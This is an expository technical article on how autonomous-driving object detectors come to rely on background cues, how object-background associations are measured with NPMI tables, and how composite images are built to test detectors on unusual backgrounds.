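# Spurious Background Correlations in Autonomous Driving Perception

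## How a driving system comes to rely on the background

In computer vision, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between a visual cue and a class of object that holds in the training images but may not hold where the model is used. Backgrounds contain many such links. Cars usually stand on asphalt and wildlife warning signs usually stand in front of trees, so a model trained on photographs of them learns to associate asphalt with cars and trees with the signs. An automated vehicle's camera system can then fail to detect a car in a field, even when the car is in plain view.

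From here on, the foreground means the pixels of the object that the model should recognise. The background is every other pixel, including road, buildings, vegetation and sky. Context is broader and includes the background, the other objects in the scene, and the object's own position, size and orientation.

### What the camera software outputs

A classifier takes a whole image, or a crop from one, and returns a score for each class ("stop sign, 0.97") but no location. A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, which lets the software separate road from sidewalk along an irregular edge.

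*Detecting What Matters* (2025) counts detection among the most important prerequisites for autonomous navigation. The paper covers road objects that fit none of a detector's classes, such as a dead animal or something falling from a building. The problem here instead involves objects from classes the detector covers well that appear in strange surroundings, such as a car in a field.

Several later stages depend on the boxes. Tracking joins the boxes from successive frames into one path per object, forecasting extends each path a short way into the future, and planning chooses a speed and course that avoid the forecast paths. *Context-Aware Feature-Fusion for Co-occurring Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the same sequence. An object that the detector never finds has no path or forecast unless another sensor, such as radar or lidar, detects it.

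Late detections also cause problems. *When Every Millisecond Counts* (2025) presents a system that raises an alarm about dangerous road users, and its failure cases include a sequence in which the detector found nothing in frames 25 and 30 because of blur and small object size. The detector did find the object by frame 35, when it was very close, but the alarm stage gave it an attention score of only 0.56 because that stage accumulates evidence over successive frames and had none from the earlier ones. Blur caused this miss, and the background may have had no part in it, but a miss caused by the background would affect the later stages in the same way. *One-Stage Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that distant pedestrians, cyclists and signs cover few pixels, and that a vehicle that misses them may have too little time to react.

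### How researchers score the output

Researchers judge a predicted box by its intersection over union (IoU), the area where it overlaps the true box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If a pedestrian's true box is 40 pixels wide and 80 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far left, the overlap is 30 × 80 = 2,400 pixels, the union is 4,000, and the IoU is 0.6. A box usually counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, so this one passes. For a distant pedestrian only 8 pixels wide, a sideways error of 4 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.33, and the box fails.

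A missed detection, or false negative, is a real object that the detector does not report. The number of misses depends on the confidence threshold, since a lower threshold lets more boxes through. Average precision (AP) summarises results across all thresholds. Each threshold gives a precision, the share of reported boxes that are right, and a recall, the share of real objects that the detector found. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve for one class, and mAP@50 is the mean AP over classes under the 0.5 IoU rule.

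A vehicle, however, runs its detector at a single confidence threshold. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), whose *ContextShift* benchmark changes the surroundings of objects, warn that AP can hide a substantial loss of recall. A detector that reports fewer boxes, both correct and incorrect, can keep a respectable AP while missing many more objects.

### Early history

Torralba's *Contextual Priming for Object Detection* (2003) treated context as helpful because simple statistics of the whole scene correlate with the objects in it. A program can use these statistics to predict which objects to expect, where to look and at what size. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on one image collection and tested them on others. Mean AP fell from 53.4% on the collection they were trained on to 27.5% on the others. Those classifiers used hand-designed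 features, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to present networks.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) extended the question to deep networks in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. They showed that a commercial recognition service labelled a cow on a pasture with 0.99 confidence but left "cow" out of its top five labels for cows on a beach. Their main experiment used fixed wildlife cameras, so the background at each location was nearly constant. A classifier mislabelled 19% of images from the locations in its training set and 41% of images from new ones. Detection was less affected, with mAP falling from about 77% to about 71%. Cropping the images to the animal's box, which removes most of the background, reduced the classifier's error rates to 8% and 20%, but the ratio of the new-location rate to the familiar-location rate rose slightly. Lighting and camera type also varied between locations,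 so background cannot account for the whole gap. Researchers still use the dataset to study geographical shift, as in *WildIng* (2026).

### Why training rewards background cues

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its average error over the training images. The usual error measure does not take into account whether the evidence came from the object or from its surroundings. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) notes that a model can improve its score with any correlation between images and labels that generalises to the test set.

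Training can favour a detector that uses the background even if it misses most cars off the road. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector finds 90% of cars on roads if it uses the background and 88% if it ignores it, while for cars off the road the figures are 40% and 80%. If one car in a thousand is off the road, the detector that uses the background finds 89.95% of all cars and the other finds 87.99%, so training will favour the first. Cars off the road would have to make up nearly 5% of the data before the second detector found more cars overall.

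Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024) looked for reliance on the background in driving detectors in *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection*. They trained one detector on sunny images from the driving simulator CARLA and mapped the image regions that contributed most to its output on cloudy ones. The map highlighted the road in front of the vehicles more than the vehicles themselves. A second detector found three of the four vehicles in another CARLA image, but only one after the researchers masked the road.

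These are single examples, but Son and colleagues also ran a broader check on Cityscapes, a set of real street images. They set a detector's internal features to zero wherever the image showed road, and separately wherever it showed sky. Removing the road made the predicted boxes much worse than removing the sky did, especially for small vehicles. This is consistent with the detector associating vehicles with roads, but doesn't prove it on its own. Road touches vehicles more often than sky does, so part of the difference may come from damage to the vehicle's outline.

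### The background as a term in the odds

A little probability makes the trade-off precise. Let O mean "this patch of the image contains a car", F the appearance of the foreground and B the background. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of a car, with no assumptions yet, as

log [P(O | F, B) / P(not O | F, B)] = log [P(O) / P(not O)] + log [P(B | O) / P(B | not O)] + log [P(F | O, B) / P(F | not O, B)]

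The last term still mixes foreground and background. To separate them one has to assume conditional independence: once it is settled whether the patch contains a car, the background carries no further information about what the foreground looks like. Then B drops out of the last term, and the log-odds become

prior term + background term + foreground term

where the foreground term is log [P(F | O) / P(F | not O)]. Son and colleagues start from the version without the assumption, P(O | F, B) = P(F | O, B) P(O | B) / P(F | B).

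For an example, again with invented numbers, say that one patch in five contains a car, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. A nearby car has an appearance 20 times as probable in car patches as in other patches. A distant car is a smudge, only twice as probable. Asphalt surrounds 90% of car patches and 30% of the rest, a ratio of 3. Grass surrounds 2% and 20%, a ratio of 0.1. In natural logarithms:

| Patch | Prior | Foreground | Background | Sum | Probability of a car |
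|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby car on asphalt | −1.39 | +3.00 | +1.10 | 2.71 | 0.94 |
| Nearby car on grass | −1.39 | +3.00 | −2.30 | −0.69 | 0.33 |
| Distant car on asphalt | −1.39 | +0.69 | +1.10 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Distant car on grass | −1.39 | +0.69 | −2.30 | −3.00 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system detects the distant car on asphalt only because of the background term, without which the car would score 0.33. The same term makes the system miss the nearby car on grass, which would otherwise score 0.83. It can also produce a false alarm, since a puddle as ambiguous as the distant car would reach 0.60 on asphalt too.

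The ratio of 0.1 for grass is correct for the training images but wrong for a festival car park, where grass surrounds most of the cars. A detector that still uses that ratio there will miss clearly visible cars.

The independence assumption is only approximate. Low sun changes the look of a car and the road under it together, and a wet road reflects the car's own lights into the camera, so a simple sum can count the same evidence twice. Fog also weakens the foreground term. A real network doesn't keep foreground and background evidence separate either. If it did, detection should improve steadily as the pairing of object and background becomes more typical, but Zlotnikov and colleagues found that performance peaked at middling levels of association and declined towards both extremes. The decomposition is useful for thinking about what a background can contribute, but it doesn't describe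 how the network works.

### Useful cues and spurious ones

Whether a background cue is a problem depends on why the object and background are linked. Cars stand on roads because of gravity and traffic law, and this is about equally true in every city. *Context-Aware Feature-Fusion for Co-occurring Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* relies on this kind of regularity when it describes road structure as largely fixed in real driving. The cue can fail after a crash, when a car may lie in a ditch, but it is good evidence almost everywhere.

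Green foliage behind a deer-warning sign is less dependable. It predicts the sign well in a wooded region in July, but in winter the same sign stands against bare branches, and on a desert highway it may stand against sand. Beery and colleagues interleaved training and test days to limit this kind of change, because splitting the images at a single date would have introduced new vegetation and a different mix of species. A shuttle that runs one wooded route in summer could use the foliage safely, so whether the foliage is safe to use depends partly on the operational design domain, the roads and conditions in which the system is meant to work.

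Other links exist only because of how people gathered the images. According to Torralba and Efros, they can come from which scenes collectors select, how photographers frame objects, how labellers separate categories, and which images serve as examples of "everything else". These choices leave detectable traces. Given only cropped cars from five datasets, their classifier identified the source dataset 61% of the time, against 20% by chance.

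If a survey team photographs cyclists in one city centre and takes all its cyclist-free images on motorways, shopfronts will predict cyclists in the dataset only because of where the team took its pictures. Similarly, if nearly every "no car" patch shows a wall or the sky, asphalt alone is almost enough to label a patch "car", and the detector has few examples from which to learn to tell a car from an empty road.

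Training doesn't distinguish among these cues, because each of them lowers the error. Testing on held-out images from the same collection doesn't distinguish them either, and Beery and colleagues complain that the most popular benchmarks test models this way. Telling a lasting cue from an accident of how the images were collected requires either knowledge of how the world works or images without the usual pairing of cue and object.

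### Should a detector use context at all?

There is a good case for using the background. *Context-Aware Feature-Fusion for Co-occurring Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* argues that current detectors still struggle with small, rare and partly hidden objects, and that many rely too heavily on the appearance of each candidate region. It proposes adding more context, including which objects tend to occur together. The table above shows why this can work: when the object itself is hard to make out, the background may provide most of the evidence. Xiao and colleagues estimate that classifiers need the background to label about 35% of the images in their benchmark correctly.

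Evidence that driving systems rely on the background comes from testing them when the usual surroundings are missing or changed. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) tested a segmentation model on street images with and without cars. Its IoU for sidewalk was 0.67 with cars and 0.40 without them, and its IoU for road was 0.86 and 0.68. This comparison is only suggestive, because streets without cars may be harder for other reasons. But the researchers also erased cars from images and filled the gaps with plausible texture, and in one of their examples the model then marked a sidewalk where there was none. Detectors tend to miss objects instead. Zlotnikov and colleagues found that changed surroundings mostly made detections disappear, with no matching rise in false ones, which leaves a planner with nothing to react to.

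The two camps differ mainly over how often an autonomous vehicle will meet an object out of its usual place, and how heavily to weigh such cases against a small gain on ordinary ones. Either side could cite the small vehicles in Son and colleagues' experiment, because context has the most to add for these vehicles and losing it also did the most harm there.

Shetty and colleagues want a model that uses context when it is available and still recognises the object when it isn't. To build one, they trained an image classifier on extra copies of its images, each with one randomly chosen object erased. Its mAP rose from 0.60 to 0.61 on the standard test and from 0.50 to 0.54 on real photographs of objects in unusual settings. The out-of-context gain was modest, and the images showed everyday objects rather than traffic, but in this experiment the gain did not come at the expense of performance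 on ordinary images.

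## Measuring which backgrounds go with which objects in a benchmark

A background-substitution test keeps an object and its label, changes the background and measures the change in the model's output. To choose the new backgrounds, its designers need to know which ones are usual for each object class. Common sense is enough to judge a cow on a beach, but it is less help with a delivery van at dusk or a cyclist on a wet road, so researchers count how often objects and backgrounds occur together. They label the background of every image in a dataset, list the object classes in each image, and build a table of object classes against background types. Each cell holds an association score, which measures how much more or less often the pair occurs together than chance predicts.

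### Where background labels come from

A scene classifier labels the image as a whole, for example as "street" or "pizzeria". *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used one to audit image datasets. The classifier was trained on Places, a large collection of photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene. Even the best model's top prediction for these categories is correct only 55% of the time, so *REVISE* merged them into 16 broad groups, such as "mountains, desert, sky". Predictions are more reliable for the broad groups, but the groups are not much use for driving, since nearly every frame from a car's camera would presumably fall under "outdoor transportation".

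Some driving datasets already include background tags. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes 100,000 video clips from drivers in the United States. Annotators tagged the images with six weather conditions, six scene types (including city streets, residential areas and highways) and three times of day. A network trained to predict the tags had an average accuracy of only about 50 to 60% on weather and scenes. If errors like these are unrelated to which objects are in the frame, they group images with different backgrounds under the same tag and pull every association score towards zero.

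A segmentation map is more precise than a tag for the whole image. Cityscapes has such maps, and BDD100K has them for 10,000 images, so one can look up what touches a given car. Road appears in practically every frame of a driving dataset, so a table that records only whether a frame contains road will show it occurring with every class about as often as chance predicts, even if a detector relies on it heavily. Backgrounds therefore have to be counted for each object, for example by looking at a ring of pixels around its box.

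When several backgrounds surround an object, labelling requires a rule for choosing one. *Better May Not Be Fairer* (Chiu, Chen and Ma, 2022) labels 20,000 small test images by background colour, using the colour that covers the most area around the object. If two colours cover about the same area, it uses the one that seems farther away. Images with no clear choice are labelled "others". On a street image, the tie-break would favour the sky or a distant building over the asphalt under the car, so the opposite rule would probably suit a driving benchmark better.

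Recording conditions are a third source. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) divides its recordings by road type (36% motorway, 52% urban, 8% residential, 4% rural) and by road surface (70% dry, 25% wet, 5% snow or ice). *Multi-label Scene Classification for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) offers similar labels for training classifiers, but it adds synthetic fog images because real ones are rare. The added images help a classifier learn what fog looks like, but they make the dataset unsuitable for measuring how often fog occurs.

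### From counts to a score

The simplest count records only whether a class is present in an image, so ten pedestrians count the same as one. Let P(o) be the share of all images that contain object class o, P(p) the share with background p, and P(o, p) the share with both. If the two were independent, P(o, p) would equal P(o)P(p). Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) measures the departure from that:

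NPMI(o, p) = [log2 P(o, p) − log2 P(o)P(p)] / [−log2 P(o, p)]

The numerator is positive when the pair occurs more often than expected by chance, negative when it occurs less often, and zero when the object and the background are independent. The denominator keeps the score between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means the object and the background never appear without each other. The score approaches −1 as a pair that would be common by chance becomes extremely rare.

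Take an invented dataset of 10,000 frames, 3,000 of which contain pedestrians:

| Background | Frames with it | Of these, with pedestrians | Chance prediction | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 2,000 | 60 | 600 | −0.45 |
| Crossing | 1,500 | 1,200 | 450 | +0.46 |

For motorways, P(o, p) is 60/10,000 = 0.006 and P(o)P(p) is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The numerator is log2 0.1 = −3.32 and the denominator is −log2 0.006 = 7.38, so the score is −0.45. For crossings, P(o, p) is 0.12, compared with 0.045 expected by chance, so the score is 1.42 / 3.06 = +0.46.

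P(o, p) has to be a share of all frames. Zlotnikov and colleagues describe it in their appendix as the share of images in scene category p that contain the object, which reads like the conditional probability P(o | p). Under that definition, the crossing would have P(o, p) = 1,200/1,500 = 0.8 and a score of about 12.9, far outside the permitted range. Their published scores are within the range, so presumably only the wording is wrong.

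NPMI also depends on how common the background is. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 frames show a school gate and all 100 contain pedestrians. The score is only +0.26 because most frames with pedestrians don't show a school gate. This is lower than the score for crossings, even though only 80% of crossing frames contain pedestrians. A designer who picks "typical" backgrounds by NPMI alone would leave out the school gate.

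Wang and colleagues use a simpler summary, the entropy of the scenes in which a class appears. It is high for people, who appear almost everywhere, and low for baseball gloves, nearly all of which are on baseball fields. Entropy is useful for finding classes with a narrow range of backgrounds, but it doesn't correct for how common each background is. In a dataset of mostly city streets, most classes will have low entropy.

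### The ContextShift table

Zlotnikov and colleagues built a table of scene-object scores for their *ContextShift* benchmark from about 1.8 million Places images, roughly 4,900 per scene category. Places has scene labels but no boxes around objects, so they found the objects with YOLO-World, a detector that accepts class names as text. They restricted it to the 80 everyday classes of COCO, a widely used detection benchmark. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, it produced about 4.6 million detections. They then recorded only whether each class was detected in each image and computed a score for each of the 365 × 80 scene-object pairs. Pizza scores +0.87 with pizzerias, about zero with indoor pubs and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

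Scores as strong as the pizzeria's are unusual. The researchers looked up the scores of 36,335 objects in unaltered COCO images, using a scene classifier to label the backgrounds. The scores ranged from −0.42 to +0.70, but the middle 60% were between −0.14 and +0.04. The invented example of motorway pedestrians above has a score of −0.45, lower than any of these.

A table made with one detector might reflect only that detector's biases, so they built a similar table from the detections of each of the five models in their benchmark and correlated it with the original. The correlation was 67.7% for both Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR, 68.4% for D-FINE, 77.8% for YOLO26M and 78.1% for RF-DETR. The squares of these figures give the share of variation each table has in common with the original, between 46% and 61%. This is enough agreement to rank backgrounds roughly from strange to typical,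 but too little to trust small differences between cells.

### Counts from driving datasets

Places and COCO are general collections, and few of their 365 scenes resemble the view from a car. For driving one would rather count in driving data, but the published audits show that the popular datasets differ a lot in what they allow. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) lists one weather condition and one time of day for Cityscapes, so the dataset can't show how any class varies with either. Tu et al. (2024), in *DriveDiTFit*, give shares for BDD100K and for nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore:

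| Condition | BDD100K | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Clear or cloudy | 66.0% | 78.1% |
| Rain | 6.9% | 21.9% |
| Snow | 7.8% | – |
| Fog | 0.1% | – |
| Day | 52.6% | 88.4% |
| Night | 40.4% | 11.6% |
| Dawn or dusk | 7.2% | – |

The weather shares for BDD100K cover only about four-fifths of the images. The fog share would be about 100 of the 100,000 labelled frames.

Object counts are just as uneven. BDD100K's training set contains 86,047 people, or 1.2 per image, while Cityscapes has 19,654, or 7.0 per image. Yu and colleagues attribute the lower density to highways and other scenes outside cities. Those scenes are useful because measuring whether pedestrians are correlated with city streets requires frames from other settings. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) counts 109,777 people and 875,024 vehicles across BDD100K's training and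 validation sets, about eight vehicles per person. For nuScenes, *nuCarla* (2025) reports 417,609 moving road users across six classes.

The measured association between object class and hour of day depends on what is counted. In *DrivIng* (2026), the mix of classes stays about the same across three recorded sequences, but the number of objects per frame falls from 20.6 by day to 15.0 at dusk and 12.8 at night. Counting all objects would show almost no association between class and hour. Counting the frames that contain each class would probably give most classes a negative score with night, because night frames contain fewer objects.

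These figures are totals for single variables, but NPMI requires the joint count for each pair. BDD100K is well suited to computing joint counts because its labelled frames have both object boxes and tags for scene, weather and time of day.

### How the counts can mislead

Scores for rare pairs are unstable. Suppose 400 of 10,000 frames contain cyclists and 100 show snow, so we would expect four to have both by chance. If the frames are independent, random variation alone will put the count between one and eight about 96% of the time, and the score between −0.15 and +0.10, so even the sign of the score can be due to chance. *Analysis of SWIR Imaging Detection Performance Under Adverse Environmental Conditions* (2026), a study of short-wave infrared cameras, warns that its detection results for rare combinations such as cyclists in snow are unreliable for this reason.

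A pair that never occurs has no NPMI score, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) computed NPMI between pairs of objects, rather than objects and scenes, in 117,266 human-annotated COCO images. They put pairs that never share an image, such as toasters and giraffes, in a separate group. They also required at least five shared images to call a pair typical.

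The infrared study recalculated its detection scores on 1,000 random resamples of the test images to make them more stable, and the same method would give an error range for an association score. With video, one should resample whole drives rather than individual frames, because a single cyclist can appear in many frames in a row. BDD100K's tracking set, for example, has about 200 labelled frames per 40-second clip.

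A second problem arises when a detector supplies the object labels, as in *ContextShift*. If 3,000 of 10,000 images contain cars, 1,000 show fields and 100 show both, the true score is −0.24. A detector that finds 90% of cars elsewhere but only 40% of those in fields would produce a score of −0.34. The table would then exaggerate how unusual the pairing is, because the detector has the weakness that the test is meant to measure. Agreement among detectors can't rule this out, since detectors trained on similar images may all miss the same cars. Having people label a few thousand images would be a better check. Gairola and colleagues avoid the problem by using COCO's own annotations.

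Then there are hidden common causes. Wang and colleagues found that 10% of BDD100K images from New York City carried the snow tag, against 0.3% of those from Northern California. Within New York, images from richer ZIP codes were more likely to contain bicycles and pedestrians. Location therefore affects both the weather and the objects. The following example borrows the two snow rates and invents everything else:

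| | Frames | Snowy | With pedestrians | Snowy with pedestrians | NPMI of snow and pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 5,000 | 500 | 2,950 | 250 | −0.06 |
| City B | 5,000 | 15 | 499 | 1 | −0.05 |
| Both together | 10,000 | 515 | 3,449 | 251 | +0.09 |

In each city, snow makes pedestrians slightly less common. When the cities are pooled, snow is associated with more pedestrians, because the snowy city is also more crowded. Hour of day can also reverse a correlation if, for example, a fleet records motorways mostly at night.

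The usual remedy is to compute the score separately for each city, season or hour, but this makes the counts smaller and brings back the rare-pair problem. A simulator can avoid the link when it generates the data. *nuCarla* picks one of 14 weather settings at random for each simulated scenario, so weather should be almost useless for predicting place. However, its weather frequencies don't match those of any real road.

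### Whether a model uses the association

A model may rely on a strong association in the data, but the association alone doesn't show that it does. Son and colleagues built a second kind of table from the model's detections. Much as in their test with road and sky, they removed one background class at a time, then counted how many detections changed and divided by the number of true objects. In Cityscapes, road again mattered for most object classes. They also rescaled the results to highlight each object's strongest link, which can make a weak link look strong. In the synthetic dataset Virtual KITTI, for example, the rescaled table tied cars to buildings, although the rate before rescaling was only 0.03.

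The data sometimes predict a model's errors. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) studied CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on COCO images balanced between women and men. The accuracy gap between the two groups correlated with how strongly each group was associated with the context, as measured by pointwise mutual information, the numerator of NPMI. Driving detectors may not follow the same pattern, and the detectors in *ContextShift* did best at middling scores.

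Comparing accuracy between backgrounds can also mislead because the objects may differ too, so a test of background reliance has to hold the object fixed. Yu and colleagues trained one detector on 30,000 city images and another on 30,000 images from elsewhere. The city detector had an AP of 29.5 on city images and 26.5 on the others. That drop is not clear evidence of trouble with unfamiliar surroundings, because the detector trained outside the city reached only 24.3 on the non-city images. The city detector probably did better there because city frames contain more objects to learn from.

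### Searching for errors instead

One can also look for a detector's errors directly, without an association table. Resnick, Litany and colleagues (2021) write in *Causal BERT* that manufacturers usually do this after a failure, by paying people to sort through the images and identify the kind of case that went wrong. To find such groups beforehand, the researchers made controlled changes to simulated driving scenes using a masked language model, a network trained to fill in missing items in a sequence, and looked for groups with high error. One group was Diamondback bikes, and using the groups they found to improve the detector raised its AP on these bikes by 30 points.

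A table of objects and backgrounds probably would not have revealed that group, because the make of a bicycle is a property of the object. Controlled changes also avoid the common-cause problem, because the experimenter can change one thing and keep the rest of the scene fixed. But the search needs a trained detector and must be rerun for each new one, while a single table can be used for many models.

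The search is also limited to what the simulator contains. *nuCarla* omits four nuScenes classes for practical reasons: construction vehicles, trailers, barriers and traffic cones. Searching its scenes therefore could not reveal that a detector misses traffic cones on grass. A count in real images could at least show that the pairing is rare and worth testing.

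## Making an image with the same object and a different background

A table of association scores can show which pairings of object and background are rare, but photographs of those pairings are hard to find. Testers usually make composites instead, cutting an object from one photograph and pasting it onto a background from another. The test is useful only if little besides the background differs between the original and the composite. This is difficult because cutting and pasting leaves marks that a network may react to.

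### The procedure

The tester starts with labelled photographs, a pool of backgrounds sorted by type, and the association table. For each object:

1. Cut out the object. Take a mask of its pixels from the dataset's own outlines or from a segmentation model, and save the pixels under the mask.
2. Fill the hole. Erase the object from its original photograph, together with its shadow and reflection, and fill the gap with an inpainting model, which invents plausible content for missing regions. Keep the filled image, because one of the controls needs it.
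3. Choose the new background by association score. Rank the backgrounds from unusual to typical for the object's class and draw from the whole range, including the object's usual type.
4. Check the background for unlabelled objects, and reject it if it already contains something the model is meant to report.
5. Place the object at a position and size that the geometry of the scene allows.
6. Blend the edges.
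7. Transfer the label. Keep the class, and compute a new box from the part of the pasted object that remains visible.
8. Run the model on the original, the composite and the controls, and record the change for each object.

In step 3, Zlotnikov and colleagues draw one background from each of 30 bands of association score. In step 4, they keep only backgrounds without detectable objects. Such a filter can miss a person standing somewhere unusual. If the tested model then detects that person, the scoring program will count the correct detection as a false alarm.

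### Masks and fills

The same cutting, filling and pasting can produce training images. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a small network to mark foreground patches, using a few hundred hand-labelled images per dataset. A second network filled the holes left by the cut-out objects, and they pasted each object onto a randomly chosen background. The quality of the fill often mattered little, and even filling the holes with scrambled pixels gave good results.

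That finding probably doesn't carry over to testing. A classifier trained on thousands of bad fills behind objects of every class can learn to ignore them. A detector under test hasn't been trained on such fills and may mistake a person-shaped smear for a person.

Roads are also hard to fill in realistically. *DrivingGaussian++* (2025) compares removal methods on driving scenes and reports that two diffusion-based editors left traces of the removed object, while LaMa, a widely used inpainting network, left visible inconsistencies. Running a detector on the filled image is a quick check. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025) erased seals from drone photographs, and their detector still found seals in 8 of 44 images. Using backgrounds that never contained an object avoids the problem.

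Masks are rarely accurate to the pixel. A mask that is too large brings a rim of the old background into the new scene, and one that is too small cuts into the object. Zlotnikov and colleagues shave one pixel off the outline, while Aghakishiyeva and colleagues add three pixels around each seal. The added pixels protect the outline but also keep a thin ring of the original ice or water. Shaving removes a larger share of small objects, so a distant pedestrian 8 pixels wide loses a quarter of her width.

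### Blending

Most blending methods mix the object F and the new background B at each pixel:

C = αF + (1 − α)B

Here α is 1 inside the object and 0 outside it. With a hard mask, α changes abruptly between these values, which leaves a sharp edge. Feathering blurs α so that the object fades out over a few pixels.

After shaving and feathering the mask, Zlotnikov and colleagues scale the object's brightness by at most 15% to bring it closer to that of the background beneath it, then blur the object slightly. The last two steps change the object, which the test is supposed to hold fixed, so the control images need the same treatment.

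Poisson blending copies the differences between neighbouring pixels instead of their colours. It looks for the pixel values f inside the mask that minimise

Σ |∇f − ∇F|²

on condition that f equals the new background along the mask's edge. The seam disappears, but the colours inside shift to fit, so a dark coat may turn pale against bright concrete. Soroco, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonWeaver*, use the method to put an edited crop back into the photograph it came from, where the surroundings already match. Across two different scenes the shift can be much larger.

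### What a driving scene adds

In a photograph of a cow on a beach, nobody can say exactly how many pixels tall the cow should be. On a flat road one can. Suppose a level camera is mounted at height h and has a focal length of f pixels. A point on the road at distance Z appears f·h/Z pixels below the horizon, and a person of height H standing there is f·H/Z pixels tall. Dividing one by the other gives

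pixel height = (H / h) × pixels from the horizon down to the feet

With a focal length f of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.5 metres up, a person 1.75 metres tall at a distance of 25 metres is 70 pixels tall, and her feet are 60 pixels below the horizon. If a tester pastes her at the same place in a frame from a lorry, whose camera is 2.5 metres up, she should be 42 pixels tall, so the 70-pixel cutout makes her appear 2.9 metres tall. A simple check on the range of heights would catch this. *PEDRA* (2025), which evaluates pedestrians in generated video, corrects the scale of a scene when the mean height of the people in it falls outside 1.4 to 2.0 metres.

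Real roads slope, so the formula is only a starting point. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas et al., 2026) inserts rendered pedestrians and cars into real driving frames to test whether driving models brake for them. This keeps the background and adds an object, the reverse of a background swap, but the placement problem is the same. The program fits a plane to the road using the lidar points (places where the laser pulses hit a surface) within 4 metres of the chosen spot. It rejects the spot if five or more points show that something is already standing there. It then adds a contact shadow, the dark patch where feet or tyres meet the road, so that the object doesn't appear to float.

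A video test also needs consistency over time. The automatic checks in *PanoPed* (2026), a synthetic pedestrian dataset, reject people whose feet sink into the ground or slide while planted, or whose bodies change size.

Lighting is harder to correct. A person photographed with the sun on her left still has a bright left side after she is pasted into a new scene. Her shadow should also point the same way as the others in that scene. Theodoridis and colleagues render their objects under diffuse light, with its colour taken from the sky, and leave out direct sun and directional shadows. This suits overcast images better than sunny ones. For cut-and-paste, the easiest solution is to take both photographs under cloudy skies. On wet roads, the reflection below the person's feet must also be removed from the old scene and added to the new one.

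Finally, a guardrail or parked car nearer to the camera should hide part of the object. Theodoridis and colleagues estimate the depth of every pixel, use lidar to set the scale, and hide the object wherever the scene is closer to the camera. They checked 100 randomly selected views by hand and found no errors, which puts the error rate below 3% with 95% confidence.

### A pedestrian moved from a crossing to a motorway shoulder

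A tester might well choose a crossing and a motorway as the two backgrounds, because pedestrians had a score of +0.46 with crossings and −0.45 with motorways in the invented counts used earlier. Suppose the source photograph shows the woman from the size example on a zebra crossing 25 metres away, on a dry, cloudy day. The new background is a motorway frame taken by a similar camera in similar weather.

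| Property | Keep or change | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Her body, clothes and pose | Keep | Cuts out the white stripes visible between her legs |
| Distance and size | Keep | Puts her feet 60 pixels below the horizon, at a height of 70 pixels |
| Position across the frame | Keep if possible | Looks for a frame with the shoulder at the same column |
| Light direction | Keep | Uses two overcast photographs |
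| Sharpness and image noise | Keep | Uses similar cameras and exposures |
| Road, barriers, buildings and sky | Change | Takes them from the motorway frame |
| Contact shadow | Change | Redraws it on the shoulder |
| Reflection | Keep absent | Avoids wet roads |
| Hidden parts | Change if necessary | Lets any nearer barrier cover her |
| Class label | Keep | Leaves it as "pedestrian" |
| Box | Change | Recomputes it from her visible pixels |
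| "On crossing" tag | Change | Deletes it |

An object's position in the frame is part of its context, so moving it can affect detection. When Zlotnikov and colleagues moved objects within their own images, four of the five detectors missed objects more often. If no motorway frame has its shoulder at the woman's horizontal position, the tester can choose a woman near the kerb instead, or move the original woman by the same distance in the control image.

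The pedestrian is walking across the camera's view, which looks normal on a crossing, but on the shoulder she seems about to step into traffic. Turning her to walk along the road would look more natural, but it would also change the object. The crossing probably also had traffic lights and other pedestrians, so moving her removes more context than just the road surface. Using a crossing with no other pedestrians reduces that difference.

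### What each method holds fixed

| Method | The object | The surroundings | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-paste | Same pixels, apart from blending | Another real photograph | Seams and mismatched light |
| Masking pixels | Same pixels | Blank or blurred | An image unlike the training data |
| Suppressing internal activations | Same pixels, but some of its features may disappear | Pixels unchanged, features removed | Internal states that don't occur in normal use |
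| Rendering in a simulator | Same 3D model | Any the simulator can draw | A synthetic look |
| Diffusion or world model | Redrawn, unless pasted back | Generated | Objects may change or vanish |

Masking the background is easy and leaves the object in place. But Aghakishiyeva and colleagues argue that blacked-out and blurred images differ statistically from anything in the dataset. If a detector misses a car surrounded by grey, it may be failing because the image is unusual, whether or not it normally relies on the road to detect cars.

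Son and colleagues' road-removal experiment on Cityscapes is an example of suppressing activations. The method doesn't change any pixels, so it needs no blending, but it may damage vehicle outlines and can't test a particular replacement background, such as grass.

A simulator allows the most controlled comparison because it can repeat a scene exactly. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) describes a benchmark that runs each CARLA world three times, varying only the test vehicle's action and whether a scripted event occurs. A background test could similarly keep a pedestrian unchanged and replace the road around her.

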